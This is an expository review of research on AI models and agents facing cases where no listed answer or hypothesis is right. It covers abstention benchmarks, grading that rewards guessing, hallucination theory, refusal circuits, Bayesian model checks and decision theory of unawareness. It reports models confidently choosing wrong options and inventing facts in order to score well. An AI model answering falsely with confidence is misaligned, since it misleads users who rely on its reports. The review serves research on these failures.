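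A lack of legal knowledge explains only part of these errors. When Demir gave the strongest models only the citation, they still picked the right holding about three times out of four. Training also made a large difference. After training on 10,000 labelled examples, Qwen3-8B picked a wrong holding in 38.1% of the items that had no right one and wrongly abstained in 7.2% of the rest, rates close to those of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

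The figures for generative models come from quick answers by mostly cheap models. Demir ran each model at its lowest reasoning setting above none, except GPT-4o-mini, which has no such setting, and let them return only an option's letter. With more reasoning, a model could check each holding against the passage and might reject all the options more often.

Some evidence suggests that more reasoning may not help much. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench*, a test across twenty datasets, that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining from questions that have no answer. Most of the models in ArcticAbstain barely reacted when the right answer was removed, even at high reasoning effort. But neither study ran the same model on missing-answer questions at several levels of effort, the test needed to settle the question for CaseHOLD.

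### Questions the model has already solved

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, used questions that a model could already answer, so that lack of knowledge would not affect the comparison. They started with 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions and recorded which ones the model got right in every repeated run. They then deleted the right option from those questions and told the model to abstain if no listed option was valid. The model lost a point if it chose a remaining option.

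GPT-5 answered 98.3% of the original questions correctly. When the right answer was not listed, it still chose a wrong option on 10.2% of the questions it had solved every time. The figure was 9.1% for Gemini 3.0 Flash, 19.4% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 45.5% for GPT-4.1-nano.

In a smaller test on 340 questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 42.2% of the questions it had reliably solved, compared with 12.8% in mathematics. Kim and Jung warn that the two question sets differ in more than subject, but the gap fits the pattern Tam and colleagues found. It also suggests that the mathematics figures are close to a best case.

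The error rate depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt mentioned only the scoring, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it had solved. Advising the model to abstain when uncertain did not lower the rate, which was 32.5%. Telling it that there might be no valid option lowered the rate to 9.1%. For this model, at least, doubt about which option is right and doubt about whether any option is right seem to respond to different prompts. An explicit warning also makes the test easier than real use, where there is no such warning.

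This design controls for ignorance but not for general caution. None of Kim and Jung's five measures shows how often a model would have abstained if the right option had still been there, so some of the better results could come from models that abstain readily. A test that combined their selection of solved questions with ArcticAbstain's paired versions would control for both ignorance and caution.

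### Grading that rewards guessing

One explanation for these failures is how developers grade their models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper on the plausible falsehoods that language models produce, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore scores higher on average if it guesses than if it abstains, so developers who select models by their scores favour those that guess.

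A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points and the model is right with probability p, answering earns on average

p − L × (1 − p)

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only when p is greater than L / (1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

A model that is 60% sure should therefore answer if a mistake loses 1 point and abstain if it loses 3. (The preprint pairs a 75% confidence threshold with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) This is again Chow's rule, with the penalty for abstaining set at 1 / (1 + L).

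Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. The later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds a demonstration with four leading models on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced the number of wrong answers but also the number of right ones, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would have ranked the more reliable system lower.

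One proposal is to state the scoring rule in the prompt, so that a model can guess when wrong answers aren't penalized and decline to answer when the penalty is high.

The argument applies better to "I don't know" than to "None of the above". In the test by Tam and colleagues, "None of the above" earns a full point when it is right, so accuracy grading rewards a model for choosing it there. Grading could still explain a habit carried over from ordinary benchmarks, where the right answer is nearly always one of the specific options. Only 352 of the 14,042 MMLU questions offer "None of the above" at all. On this account, models seldom reject all the listed options because doing so has seldom been right, and penalties for wrong answers would not remove this closed-world assumption.

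Tests of whether models respond to stated penalties give mixed results. Kim and Jung varied the penalty for a wrong choice from half a point to two points, and the share of wrong choices hardly changed. However, a correct choice earned four points, so the confidence needed to break even rose only from 11% to 33%. A model with 40% confidence in its choice would have been right to answer under either penalty.

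In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) asked models trivia questions and told them to answer only if they were more than 50%, 75% or 90% likely to be right. The questions had no options to choose from, so they tested how models handle not knowing an answer, rather than how they handle a list that lacks the right one. The main test covered 12 versions of small open models.

At the 75% threshold, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain" raised this to 91%. A higher threshold should not reduce abstention, but raising it from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it. Some models declined a question at one threshold and then answered it at a stricter one, which makes no sense if their confidence stayed the same.

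A model that already abstains on more than 90% of questions has little room to abstain more. Moon therefore also points to four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions. Raising the threshold increased these rates by at most 3.4 percentage points. In a separate test, he told the small models how likely their answer was to be right, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They scored 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

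Applying the threshold outside the model worked better. Moon asked each model to judge whether its own answer was correct, used labelled questions to convert that judgement into a realistic probability, and accepted only answers above the threshold. That was 46% of answers at the 50% threshold, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But the procedure depended on suitable labelled questions. When Moon calibrated it on one trivia collection and applied it to another at the 75% threshold, the procedure scored worse than abstaining from every question would have.

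He also trained one model to follow stated thresholds. At a threshold of 75%, it answered 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% when the prompt also asked it to keep its reply to a few words.

These results are stronger evidence against the proposed remedy, at least for small models, than against the explanation. Kalai and colleagues trace the problem to the scores that developers use when they train and select models, and adding a sentence to a prompt doesn't change how a model was trained or selected. Larger models did somewhat better. Moon reports that the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, although at 75% and 90% they too would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

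A direct test would train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare how they handle missing answers. ArcticAbstain provides only weak evidence. The two ChatGPT 5.6 models it tested almost never abstained, while ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of questions that included the right answer. A developer can evidently release a cautious model even though accuracy benchmarks dominate, but the test does not show what made the model cautious.

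### Facts seen once in training

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because of grading but originate in pretraining, when a model learns from a huge collection of text to predict what comes next. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by reading them.

Suppose that in a collection of 100 million statements about birthdays, 20% concern people whose birthdays are mentioned only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of further statements would concern people whose birthdays are missing from the collection. A model trained on the collection can only guess these birthdays, and a random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365. Pretraining still pushes the model to state birthdays about as often as people do in the text, so about 20% of its statements about birthdays should be false. Most of these errors concern people whose birthdays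 the model has never read. The birthdays mentioned once are used only to estimate how many such people there are.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) introduced a bound of this kind, and Kalai and colleagues extended it to cover questions and the reply "I don't know". For birthdays, with probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration, here a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the text. If N is 100 million and δ is zero, a share of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least 18%. With one million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to under 8%.

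The bound applies to a model straight after pretraining, before developers train it to behave as an assistant. It also assumes δ is small. A model that replied "I don't know" to every question about an obscure birthday would avoid the errors but have a large δ. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives this ability to abstain as the reason hallucinations are not inevitable. Real facts are also less arbitrary than the theorem assumes. A model that has never read where someone studied can still make a good guess from the person's nationality and profession.

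For multiple-choice tests, the theory explains why a model doesn't know an answer, but not why it fails to reject a list of wrong ones. A finding reported in a single Arctic paper may appear only a few times in the training text, which would help explain why so many models did poorly on ArcticAbstain even when the right answer was among the options. The theory does not explain why GPT-5 picks a wrong number after solving the same problem correctly in every earlier run.

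### A default refusal and familiar names

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person. They broke the model's internal activity down into features, patterns they could label by what triggers them.

The model plays out a simple competition:

1. One group of features leads it to reply that it cannot answer. These are active by default when a user asks the assistant a question.
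2. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates another group, which stands for known people and known answers.
3. The features for known people and answers suppress the refusal, and the model replies that Jordan plays basketball.
4. An invented name, Michael Batkin, does not activate them strongly enough, so the refusal stays on.

To check that these features cause the behaviour, the researchers altered them directly. When they switched on the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, the model stopped declining and claimed that he played chess.

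The arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that recognising his name suppressed the refusal, even though the model lacked the information it needed to answer.

This account is compatible with the grading argument, since training could make the refusal easier to suppress by rewarding guessing, or harder by rewarding caution. The circuit also resembles the mechanism that Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis proposes for image classifiers, in which the model responds to whether something familiar is present, not to novelty itself.

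The evidence comes from a small number of prompts and one model. Lindsey and colleagues worked with a simplified replacement for the network and reported that their methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) independently found comparable signals for known and unknown names in Google's Gemma models. Strengthening these signals could make a model refuse questions about people it knew or invent facts about people it did not. Moon cites a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues in which a model's confidence predicted whether it would abstain and, in one model, helped cause the abstention.

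All of this work concerns whether a model can recall something about the subject of a question. In a missing-answer test, the model may know the subject well, but the correct answer is not among the options. If the same circuit governs multiple-choice questions, a well-known case in CaseHOLD would suppress the refusal just as Karpathy's name did, even if the right holding was missing. To reject all the options, the model would have to compare each one with what it recalls and find that none matches.

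## When no hypothesis explains the evidence

A robot or software agent has to explain evidence that keeps arriving, and it commonly does this by Bayesian updating. The agent starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, and divides each product by the sum of the products. The results, called posterior probabilities, add up to one even when every hypothesis fits the data badly.

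Suppose a machine prints a row of 20 results, ten heads and ten tails. The agent considers three hypotheses and gives each the same prior. Under all three, the machine tosses a coin, so no result depends on the ones before it, but the chance of heads differs.

| Chance of heads | Probability of the data | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10⁻⁶ | 0.83 |
| 27.5% | 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 |
| 72.5% | 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 |

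The 50% hypothesis ends with a probability of 10⁻⁶ / (1.2 × 10⁻⁶), or 0.83. The result would be the same if all three probabilities were a billion times smaller, just as softmax gives the same output when every logit falls by the same amount.

A fair coin gives every particular row of 20 results a probability of about one in a million, so a probability that low is not in itself a sign of trouble. But suppose the machine printed heads, tails, heads, tails, and so on without exception. Anyone looking at this row would suspect that the machine alternates. If it does, all three hypotheses are false, but the posterior would not show it, because the row has ten heads and so produces the same table as a jumbled row with ten heads.

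### Settling on the least bad hypothesis

More data can make the agent surer of a false hypothesis. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe what happens after n observations when every hypothesis is false. Up to a constant,

posterior of θ ≈ prior of θ × e^(−n × (d(θ) − d*))

Here d(θ) measures how much worse hypothesis θ predicts each observation than the true distribution does, and d* is the lowest value of d(θ) in the hypothesis space. The posterior of any hypothesis with d(θ) above d* shrinks exponentially. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the agent considers only 50% and 80%. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the odds are about 4,700 to 1 in favour of 50%.

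If two hypotheses are equally bad, the agent may never settle on one. Suppose the coin is fair and the agent considers only a 30% or a 70% chance of heads. The odds favour 70% by about 4,800 to 1 when heads are ten ahead, and 30% by the same margin when tails are ten ahead. Gelman and Shalizi cite a proof that such swings can go on forever. They also warn that the least bad hypothesis by this measure may not give the best predictions, or accurate values for the quantities a scientist cares about.

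### Comparing the data with simulations

To find misfit, the agent has to compare the data with what its hypotheses would normally produce. Gelman and Shalizi, following the statistician George Box and others, recommend posterior predictive checks:

1. Compute the posterior from the observed data.
2. Draw a hypothesis at random according to the posterior, and use it to simulate a data set of the same size.
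3. Calculate a chosen statistic for the simulated data, such as how often the result changes from one toss to the next.
4. Repeat many times, and find the share of simulated data sets that are at least as extreme as the real one.

The alternating row changes 19 times, which is the maximum possible. A fair coin changes 9.5 times on average, and only about one simulated row in 620,000 would reach 19. The check is therefore strong evidence against all three hypotheses together, and it does not require a fourth. A jumbled row with nine or ten changes would pass.

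Whether the data pass the check depends on the statistic. If the agent counted heads, the alternating row would pass too, because it has the ten heads that the leading hypothesis predicts. Gelman and Shalizi therefore treat a pass as good evidence only if a faulty model would probably have failed. They also expect any model in social science to fail some check once there are enough data, so they use checks to learn how a model is wrong.

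In studying American elections, for example, Gelman and his co-workers first assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. The model's curves did not match their survey averages, so they let the effect vary by state, without ever computing the probability that either model was true. They then found that the voting gap between rich and poor was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

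### Whether such checks are Bayesian

A strict Bayesian can object that an agent able to suspect alternation should have included it as a hypothesis. Suppose the agent had given a prior of 1 in 1,000 to the hypothesis that the result changes 95% of the time. The alternating row has a probability of 0.19 under that hypothesis, so ordinary updating would raise the hypothesis's probability to 99.8%, and the check would be unnecessary. Gelman and Shalizi quote a 1995 textbook by Schervish that gives such tests "no role to play in the Bayesian framework".

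They reply that nobody can list every alternative in advance, and that adding "none of the above" as one more hypothesis is not a small technical fix. The share from step 4 is a legitimate probability within the model, but rejecting the model because of it is not a Bayesian update. Gelman and Shalizi accept this. They distinguish the Bayesian agent, which is certain that one of its hypotheses is exactly true, from the scientist who uses the agent, lacks that certainty, and checks the model. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) notes that Gelman considers this philosophy underdeveloped.

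An autonomous agent works without a scientist, so its designer has to build in the check and choose the statistics beforehand. Counting changes is obvious only to someone who has thought of alternation. Still, a check needs less foresight than a full hypothesis, which must give a probability to every possible row.

Checks matter even more when a neural network does the updating. In amortized Bayesian inference, a network trains on many simulated data sets and learns to output the posterior directly. If real data differ from the simulations, its output may depart from the correct posterior for the assumed model. According to *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes software for this method, the output may no longer correspond to any coherent Bayesian update.

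*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) tests for this by having a network reduce each data set to a few summary numbers, then measuring how far the summaries of real data lie from those of simulated data. One experiment involved estimating two means, which requires only two summary numbers. A network limited to two missed errors in the assumed noise, but a network with more than two detected them. Li and colleagues' objection to image classifiers also applies here, because a network that keeps only what its task requires can discard the signs of something new.

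### A robot that learns less when it cannot explain a correction

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built a check into the updating itself. Their robot arm carries a cup and learns how a person wants it to move. It can consider a few features of a path, such as its distance from the table or from a laptop. A hypothesis θ is a set of weights on these features, which together give each path a cost. The robot assumes that people tend to choose cheap paths:

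P(path, given θ and β) = e^(−β × cost of path) / (sum of e^(−β × cost) over all possible paths)

β measures how closely the person's choices follow the costs. Most earlier methods fix it in advance, but Bobu and colleagues' robot estimates it together with θ.

Suppose a hypothesis assigns penalties of 1, 2 and 3 to three paths. With β = 3, a person would choose the path with the lowest penalty 95% of the time and the one with the highest penalty 0.2% of the time. With β = 0, the person chooses at random, with a 33% probability for each path. If the person demonstrates the path with the highest penalty, a low β explains the choice better. When β comes out low under every hypothesis, the robot can flag the demonstration. It also learns little about which hypothesis is right, because all of them predict the same behaviour at β = 0.

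Twelve people demonstrated paths for the arm. When they kept the cup away from the laptop, a feature in the robot's model, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced high confidence in the right hypothesis. β was low throughout when they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a feature the model lacked. But from a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot then assigned high confidence to the hypothesis that the person cared about the laptop, so like the image detectors, it failed to detect something new that resembled something familiar.

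For pushes during a task, the full calculation was too slow, so the robot compares each push with the smallest one that would have changed its known features by the same amount. A mostly sideways push is an inefficient way to lower the cup, which suggests that the person wanted something else. The robot then updates its weights by

change in weights = −α × P(explained) × (change in features caused by the push)

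where α sets the size of the step and P(explained) is the estimated probability that the known features account for the push. Earlier methods in effect set this probability to 1. To calibrate it, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from another 12 people whose aims they knew.

In the main user study, 12 participants corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. Each participant used both the new and the older method without knowing which was which. In half of the tasks, the robot lacked the relevant feature. The researchers measured regret, the gap in features between the robot's final path and the ideal one.

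| | Robot lacked the feature | Robot had the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with the new method (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Total movement of the weights during learning | Less with the new method (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046). They reported no significant difference in how well the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted. This is unsurprising, because the method keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but cannot teach it a feature it lacks.

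The method cannot distinguish a missing hypothesis from a wrong assumption about how people behave. Participants who were asked to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, while the robot's cost function favoured pushing it straight down. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, even though the robot already had the right feature. Bobu and colleagues consider the opposite error, failing to detect a missing hypothesis, more fundamental. A richer hypothesis space nearly always contains something that explains a single demonstration, so the robot needs many varied demonstrations to rule out every hypothesis.

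### Doubting a stated goal

A designer can also leave something out when writing down an agent's goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot whose reward function adds points for reaching a target and subtracts points for crossing grass. The designer never thinks of lava, so the function contains no penalty for it, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive straight through lava.

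Inverse reward design treats the written function as evidence about what the designer wants. The probability that a designer would write it is proportional to

e^(β × average true reward of the behaviour it produces in training)

where β now measures the designer's skill. Because the training environment has no lava, two true rewards that differ only on lava explain the written function equally well. The robot therefore stays as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

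Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the target is worth 10, a detour subtracts 2, and the robot considers three values for crossing a lava cell equally likely.

| Value of crossing lava | Short cut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 15 | 8 |
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| −5 | 5 | 8 |
| Average | 10 | 8 |
| Worst case | 5 | 8 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot takes the detour because it chooses the path with the best worst case, whereas a robot that maximises the average takes the short cut.

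On simulated maps with 5% lava, the cautious robot avoided lava far more often than the literal one, even when it had no lava sensor and received only 50 raw measurements for each cell. Both did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could label terrain only as dirt, grass or target. If the classifier labels lava "target", the literal robot's reward favors driving there.

Caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. Unlike Bobu and colleagues' robot, it never tests whether its hypothesis space is adequate, so that space must include a reasonable approximation of the true reward from the start. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) has the robot also ask a human questions as unknown features turn up after deployment, and keeps it cautious while it is still learning.

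### Games whose rules change without notice

SAIL-ON, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, tested agents on changes their developers could not prepare for. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) concerns novelty that violates the assumptions in an agent's model of the world, and lists eight levels at which this can happen, from new objects to new rules, goals and events.

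One of the test games was Monopoly. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) explains the procedure. An agent plays a series of games, and partway through the series, the evaluators change the game without announcing it. They keep the planned changes secret from the developers. The agent has to signal when it is confident that something has changed, and the evaluators compare how often it wins before and after the change.

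*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports results for an agent that did best on most measures in that round. The agent keeps a list of expected values, such as rents and the odds of each dice roll, and updates its strategy when one of them changes. Each trial had 100 games against three standard opponents. The agent won 76% of games before any change.

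| What changed | Detected: easy, medium, hard | Games won afterwards: easy, medium, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Values, such as rents | 90%, 90%, 75% | 70%, 94%, 62% |
| New classes of objects or actions | 40%, 47%, 48% | 71%, 65%, 29% |
| Layout, such as the order of properties | 52%, 32%, 32% | 75%, 78%, 82% |

The agent was best at detecting changes to the kind of value it already tracked. A trial counted as a detection only if the agent raised no false alarm before the change, so the figures do not separate missed changes from early false alarms.

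Better detection did not mean better recovery. The agent missed most of the layout changes and won as often as before. It detected almost half of the hard class changes, yet its win rate fell to 29%, little more than the 25% expected with four equal players. The best competing agent detected only 24% of those changes but won 43% of the games. A change can be easy to miss because it has little effect on the game, and an agent that detects a change may still play badly under the new rules.

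People did well on a similar test in *NovPhy* (2023), which applied the SAIL-ON procedure to a physics game, with eight changes in each of five kinds of task. Human players usually noticed a change in the first level that contained it, and they scored above 80% in most of the 40 combinations of change and task. In some combinations, players who took longer to notice the change also tended to do worse.

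### Language-model agents in altered environments

Language-model agents start with no explicit list of expected values, but their plans still rest on assumptions. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested seven models on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. For each task, GPT-5.5 examined successful solutions, found an assumption the instructions did not mention, and altered the environment to make it false. For instance, a folder that the solution wrote to might become read-only. The researchers kept an altered task only if the old solution failed and GPT-5.5 could still find a new one. They did not tell the agents about the change.

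These are the success rates on one of their three task collections:

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |

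Models that did better on the original tasks did not always recover better. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5 points on the original tasks but lost to it by 12 on the altered ones. More reasoning helped some models. On the altered tasks, GPT-5.4-mini rose from 41.5% at low effort to 61.9% at high effort, but Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort.

Telling the agents exactly what had changed recovered an average of 72% of the lost performance. A step-by-step analysis suggests that at least some of them had noticed the change without being told. GPT-5.5 recognised that something was different in 80.6% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of runs and revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with only 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Weaker models more often repeated a command that had already failed.

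GPT-5.5 built the tasks, and a judge based on it assigned these stages, which may have influenced the comparison. The judge assessed only altered tasks, so the recognition rates do not measure how often an agent would suspect a change in an unaltered task.

Training on altered tasks improved recovery. When Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary tasks, it solved 57% of the original test tasks but only 11% of the altered ones. When half of the training tasks were altered versions of the other half, it solved 60% of the original test tasks and 29% of the altered ones. Also training it to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying raised these figures to 64% and 38%.

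## Unawareness in decision theory

When an agent's plan fails because a folder is read-only, the agent may have considered that possibility unlikely, or it may never have considered it. Decision theory handles the first case by assigning the possibility a low probability. The second case is unawareness, which the standard theory has no obvious way to represent.

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the decision-makers did not weigh the plant's effect on the climate, because hardly anyone knew that burning coal could change the climate. Someone who forgets to consider health when choosing a career is also unaware in this sense, although a reminder would be enough to make her aware.

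### Zero probability and no probability

Suppose a vet is treating a dog that will not eat. She assigns a probability of 0.6 to an infection and 0.4 to poisoning. She has considered an allergy and ruled it out, so she assigns it 0. She has never heard of a newly discovered virus, so she assigns it no probability, not even 0.

The vet can put a price on a bet about the allergy. She would pay nothing for a ticket worth $100 if the dog has the allergy. Nobody can offer her the same bet on the virus without making her aware of it. She also can't update the virus's probability on new evidence, because she hasn't assigned it one. If the allergy has probability 0, so does the combination of the allergy and any test result. *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (Romanovskiy, 2022) shows that ordinary updating therefore leaves the allergy's probability at 0 forever.

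*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) uses two historical examples to distinguish consequences nobody had imagined from unnoticed links between known things. Syphilis was a consequence of sex that Europeans had never imagined before the voyages to America. French doctors in Panama knew about yellow fever and about the bowls of water they had placed under the legs of hospital beds to keep ants out, but not that mosquitoes breeding in the bowls carried the disease. Karni and Vierø's theory treats such a link as conceivable, because it combines known parts, but gives it probability 0 until evidence for it appears. The doctors probably never thought of the link, so the 0 describes their behavior better than their beliefs.

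### Why a single state space fails

Economists usually represent knowledge with a set of states, each a complete description of how things might be. A person knows something if it is true in every state she considers possible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that such a model leaves no room for unawareness if it meets four conditions that all look reasonable:

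1. If the vet is unaware of the virus, she does not know about it, and she does not know that she does not know.
2. She never knows that she is unaware of that particular virus.
3. If she is unaware of the virus, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.
4. She knows anything that is true in every state.

Suppose she is unaware of the virus. By condition 2, in every state she does not know that she is unaware of it, so by condition 4 she knows that she does not know this. But by condition 3 she is also unaware of her own unawareness, so by condition 1 she does not know that she does not know this. This is a contradiction, so she cannot be unaware of the virus or, by the same argument, of anything else.

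Dropping condition 4 makes the problem worse. If people know whatever follows from what they know, anyone who fails to know a trivial truth knows nothing. The vet, being unaware of one virus, would then know nothing. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that condition 4 should be revised instead, because an unaware person violates it anyway.

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) uses several state spaces, each with its own vocabulary. States in the richer space specify whether the dog has the virus, while those in the poorer space cover only infection and poisoning. The true state may be one in the richer space where the dog has the virus, but every state the vet considers possible is in the poorer space. The statement "she does not know that she is unaware of the virus" mentions the virus, so it has no meaning in the poorer space. It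 is therefore no longer a trivial truth that the vet must know, which removes the contradiction.

### Making room for a new possibility

The vet now reads about the virus and gives it a probability of 0.2. The other two probabilities must shrink, because the total cannot exceed 1. Karni and Vierø's rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps their ratio fixed. Infection falls from 0.6 to 0.48 and poisoning from 0.4 to 0.32, so infection is still one and a half times as probable as poisoning.

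Reverse Bayesianism is named for how it reverses ordinary updating. When evidence rules out a hypothesis, Bayes' rule divides its probability among the remaining hypotheses in proportion to their existing probabilities. When a new hypothesis is discovered, reverse Bayesianism takes probability from the old ones in the same proportions. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from the assumption that the discovery does not change a person's preferences among bets that depend only on the old possibilities.

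The rule does not determine the 0.2. If the vet assigned the virus 0.05, the probability of infection would fall only to 0.57, and if she assigned it 0.5, the probability would fall to 0.30. All three assignments are consistent with the rule. If a drug for infections is worth giving only when an infection is more likely than not, she should give it if she assigns the virus 0.05 and withhold it in the other two cases. Schipper's rule for betting on unnamed kinds does provide such a number, but only for repeated draws that all happen in the same way.

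### When the discovery is itself evidence

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that a rational person can break the rule. In one example, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that the two are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, a possibility that had not occurred to him.

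Suppose that before that evening, the man gave an affair a probability of 0.1 and a warm friendship 0.9. He thought a secret visit had a probability of 0.3 if they were having an affair and 0.01 if they were friends. After the visit, the odds are 0.1 × 0.3 to 0.9 × 0.01, which makes an affair 77% probable. Once he thinks of the party, he realizes that friends would have a reason for secrecy, so he raises the 0.01 to 0.1. The odds become 0.03 to 0.09, and the probability of an affair drops to 25%. The ratio of affair to friendship has fallen from more than 3 to a third, even though he has seen nothing new.

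The rule can also fail when no new alternative appears and the old ones are only subdivided. Suppose a woman thinks tonight's foreign film is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to her that its language could be easy or difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so she gives easy language a probability of 80%. She associates easy language with thrillers, and puts the chance of a thriller at 70% if the language is easy and 30% if it is difficult. Her probability of a thriller therefore rises from 50% to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%.

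Defenders of the rule could split the learning into two steps. The man first adds the party to his list, keeping the old ratio, and then revises the ratio. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step unmotivated because nothing prompts it. In the party example, though, the man revises the ratio because he is reinterpreting a visit he has already seen. Even so, a rule that covers only the first step doesn't account for this revision.

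Steele and Stefánsson also consider a weaker principle, Awareness Rigidity, which requires the old probabilities to stay the same on the supposition that one of the old possibilities is true. The vet satisfies it, because 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.32) is still 0.6. In the film example, the old possibilities still cover everything, so the principle would forbid any change, and they reject it for such cases. They leave open whether it holds when a person becomes aware of a new alternative. They conclude that reverse Bayesianism applies when the discovery is irrelevant to the two possibilities in the ratio. A person therefore must judge relevance before using the rule. Romanovskiy agrees that the rule has exceptions but keeps it as part of a more general procedure for revising beliefs.

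### Knowing that something is missing

Awareness of unawareness means believing that there are possibilities one has not thought of, without being able to describe them. This is compatible with the second of the four conditions above. The vet can know that there are diseases she has never thought of, even though she cannot know that she has never thought of that particular virus.

Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, use "shadow propositions" to represent a person's vague idea of things she has not conceived. When she discovers one of these things, the real proposition replaces a shadow proposition. She then rules out any state that had no shadow proposition to replace, because in that state there was nothing left to discover.

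A discovery can also be evidence because it shows that a person was missing something. Suppose an employee watches a colleague make strange decisions. He is 90% sure that he understands the situation fully, and if he does, there is a 20% chance that the colleague is acting sensibly. If he is missing something, the chance is 60%. The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 24%. He then learns of a consideration he had never thought of. Whatever it is, he was missing something, so the chance that the colleague is acting sensibly rises to 60%. Halpern and Piermont use a case like this, without the numbers, to argue against reverse Bayesianism.

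### A utility for the undescribed

In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) extend their theory with a consequence x, defined as "none of the consequences I can name". Their example is a choice between two medicines, each of which may succeed or fail. One has been in use for years, and the other is newly approved and may have unforeseen side effects. A state specifies the consequence of each medicine, so the three possible consequences (success, failure and x) give nine states, four of which don't involve x.

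From a person's choices, the theory derives a probability for every state and a utility for every consequence, including x. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and a patient has these beliefs:

| | Success | Failure | Something undescribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old medicine | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| New medicine | 70% | 20% | 10% |

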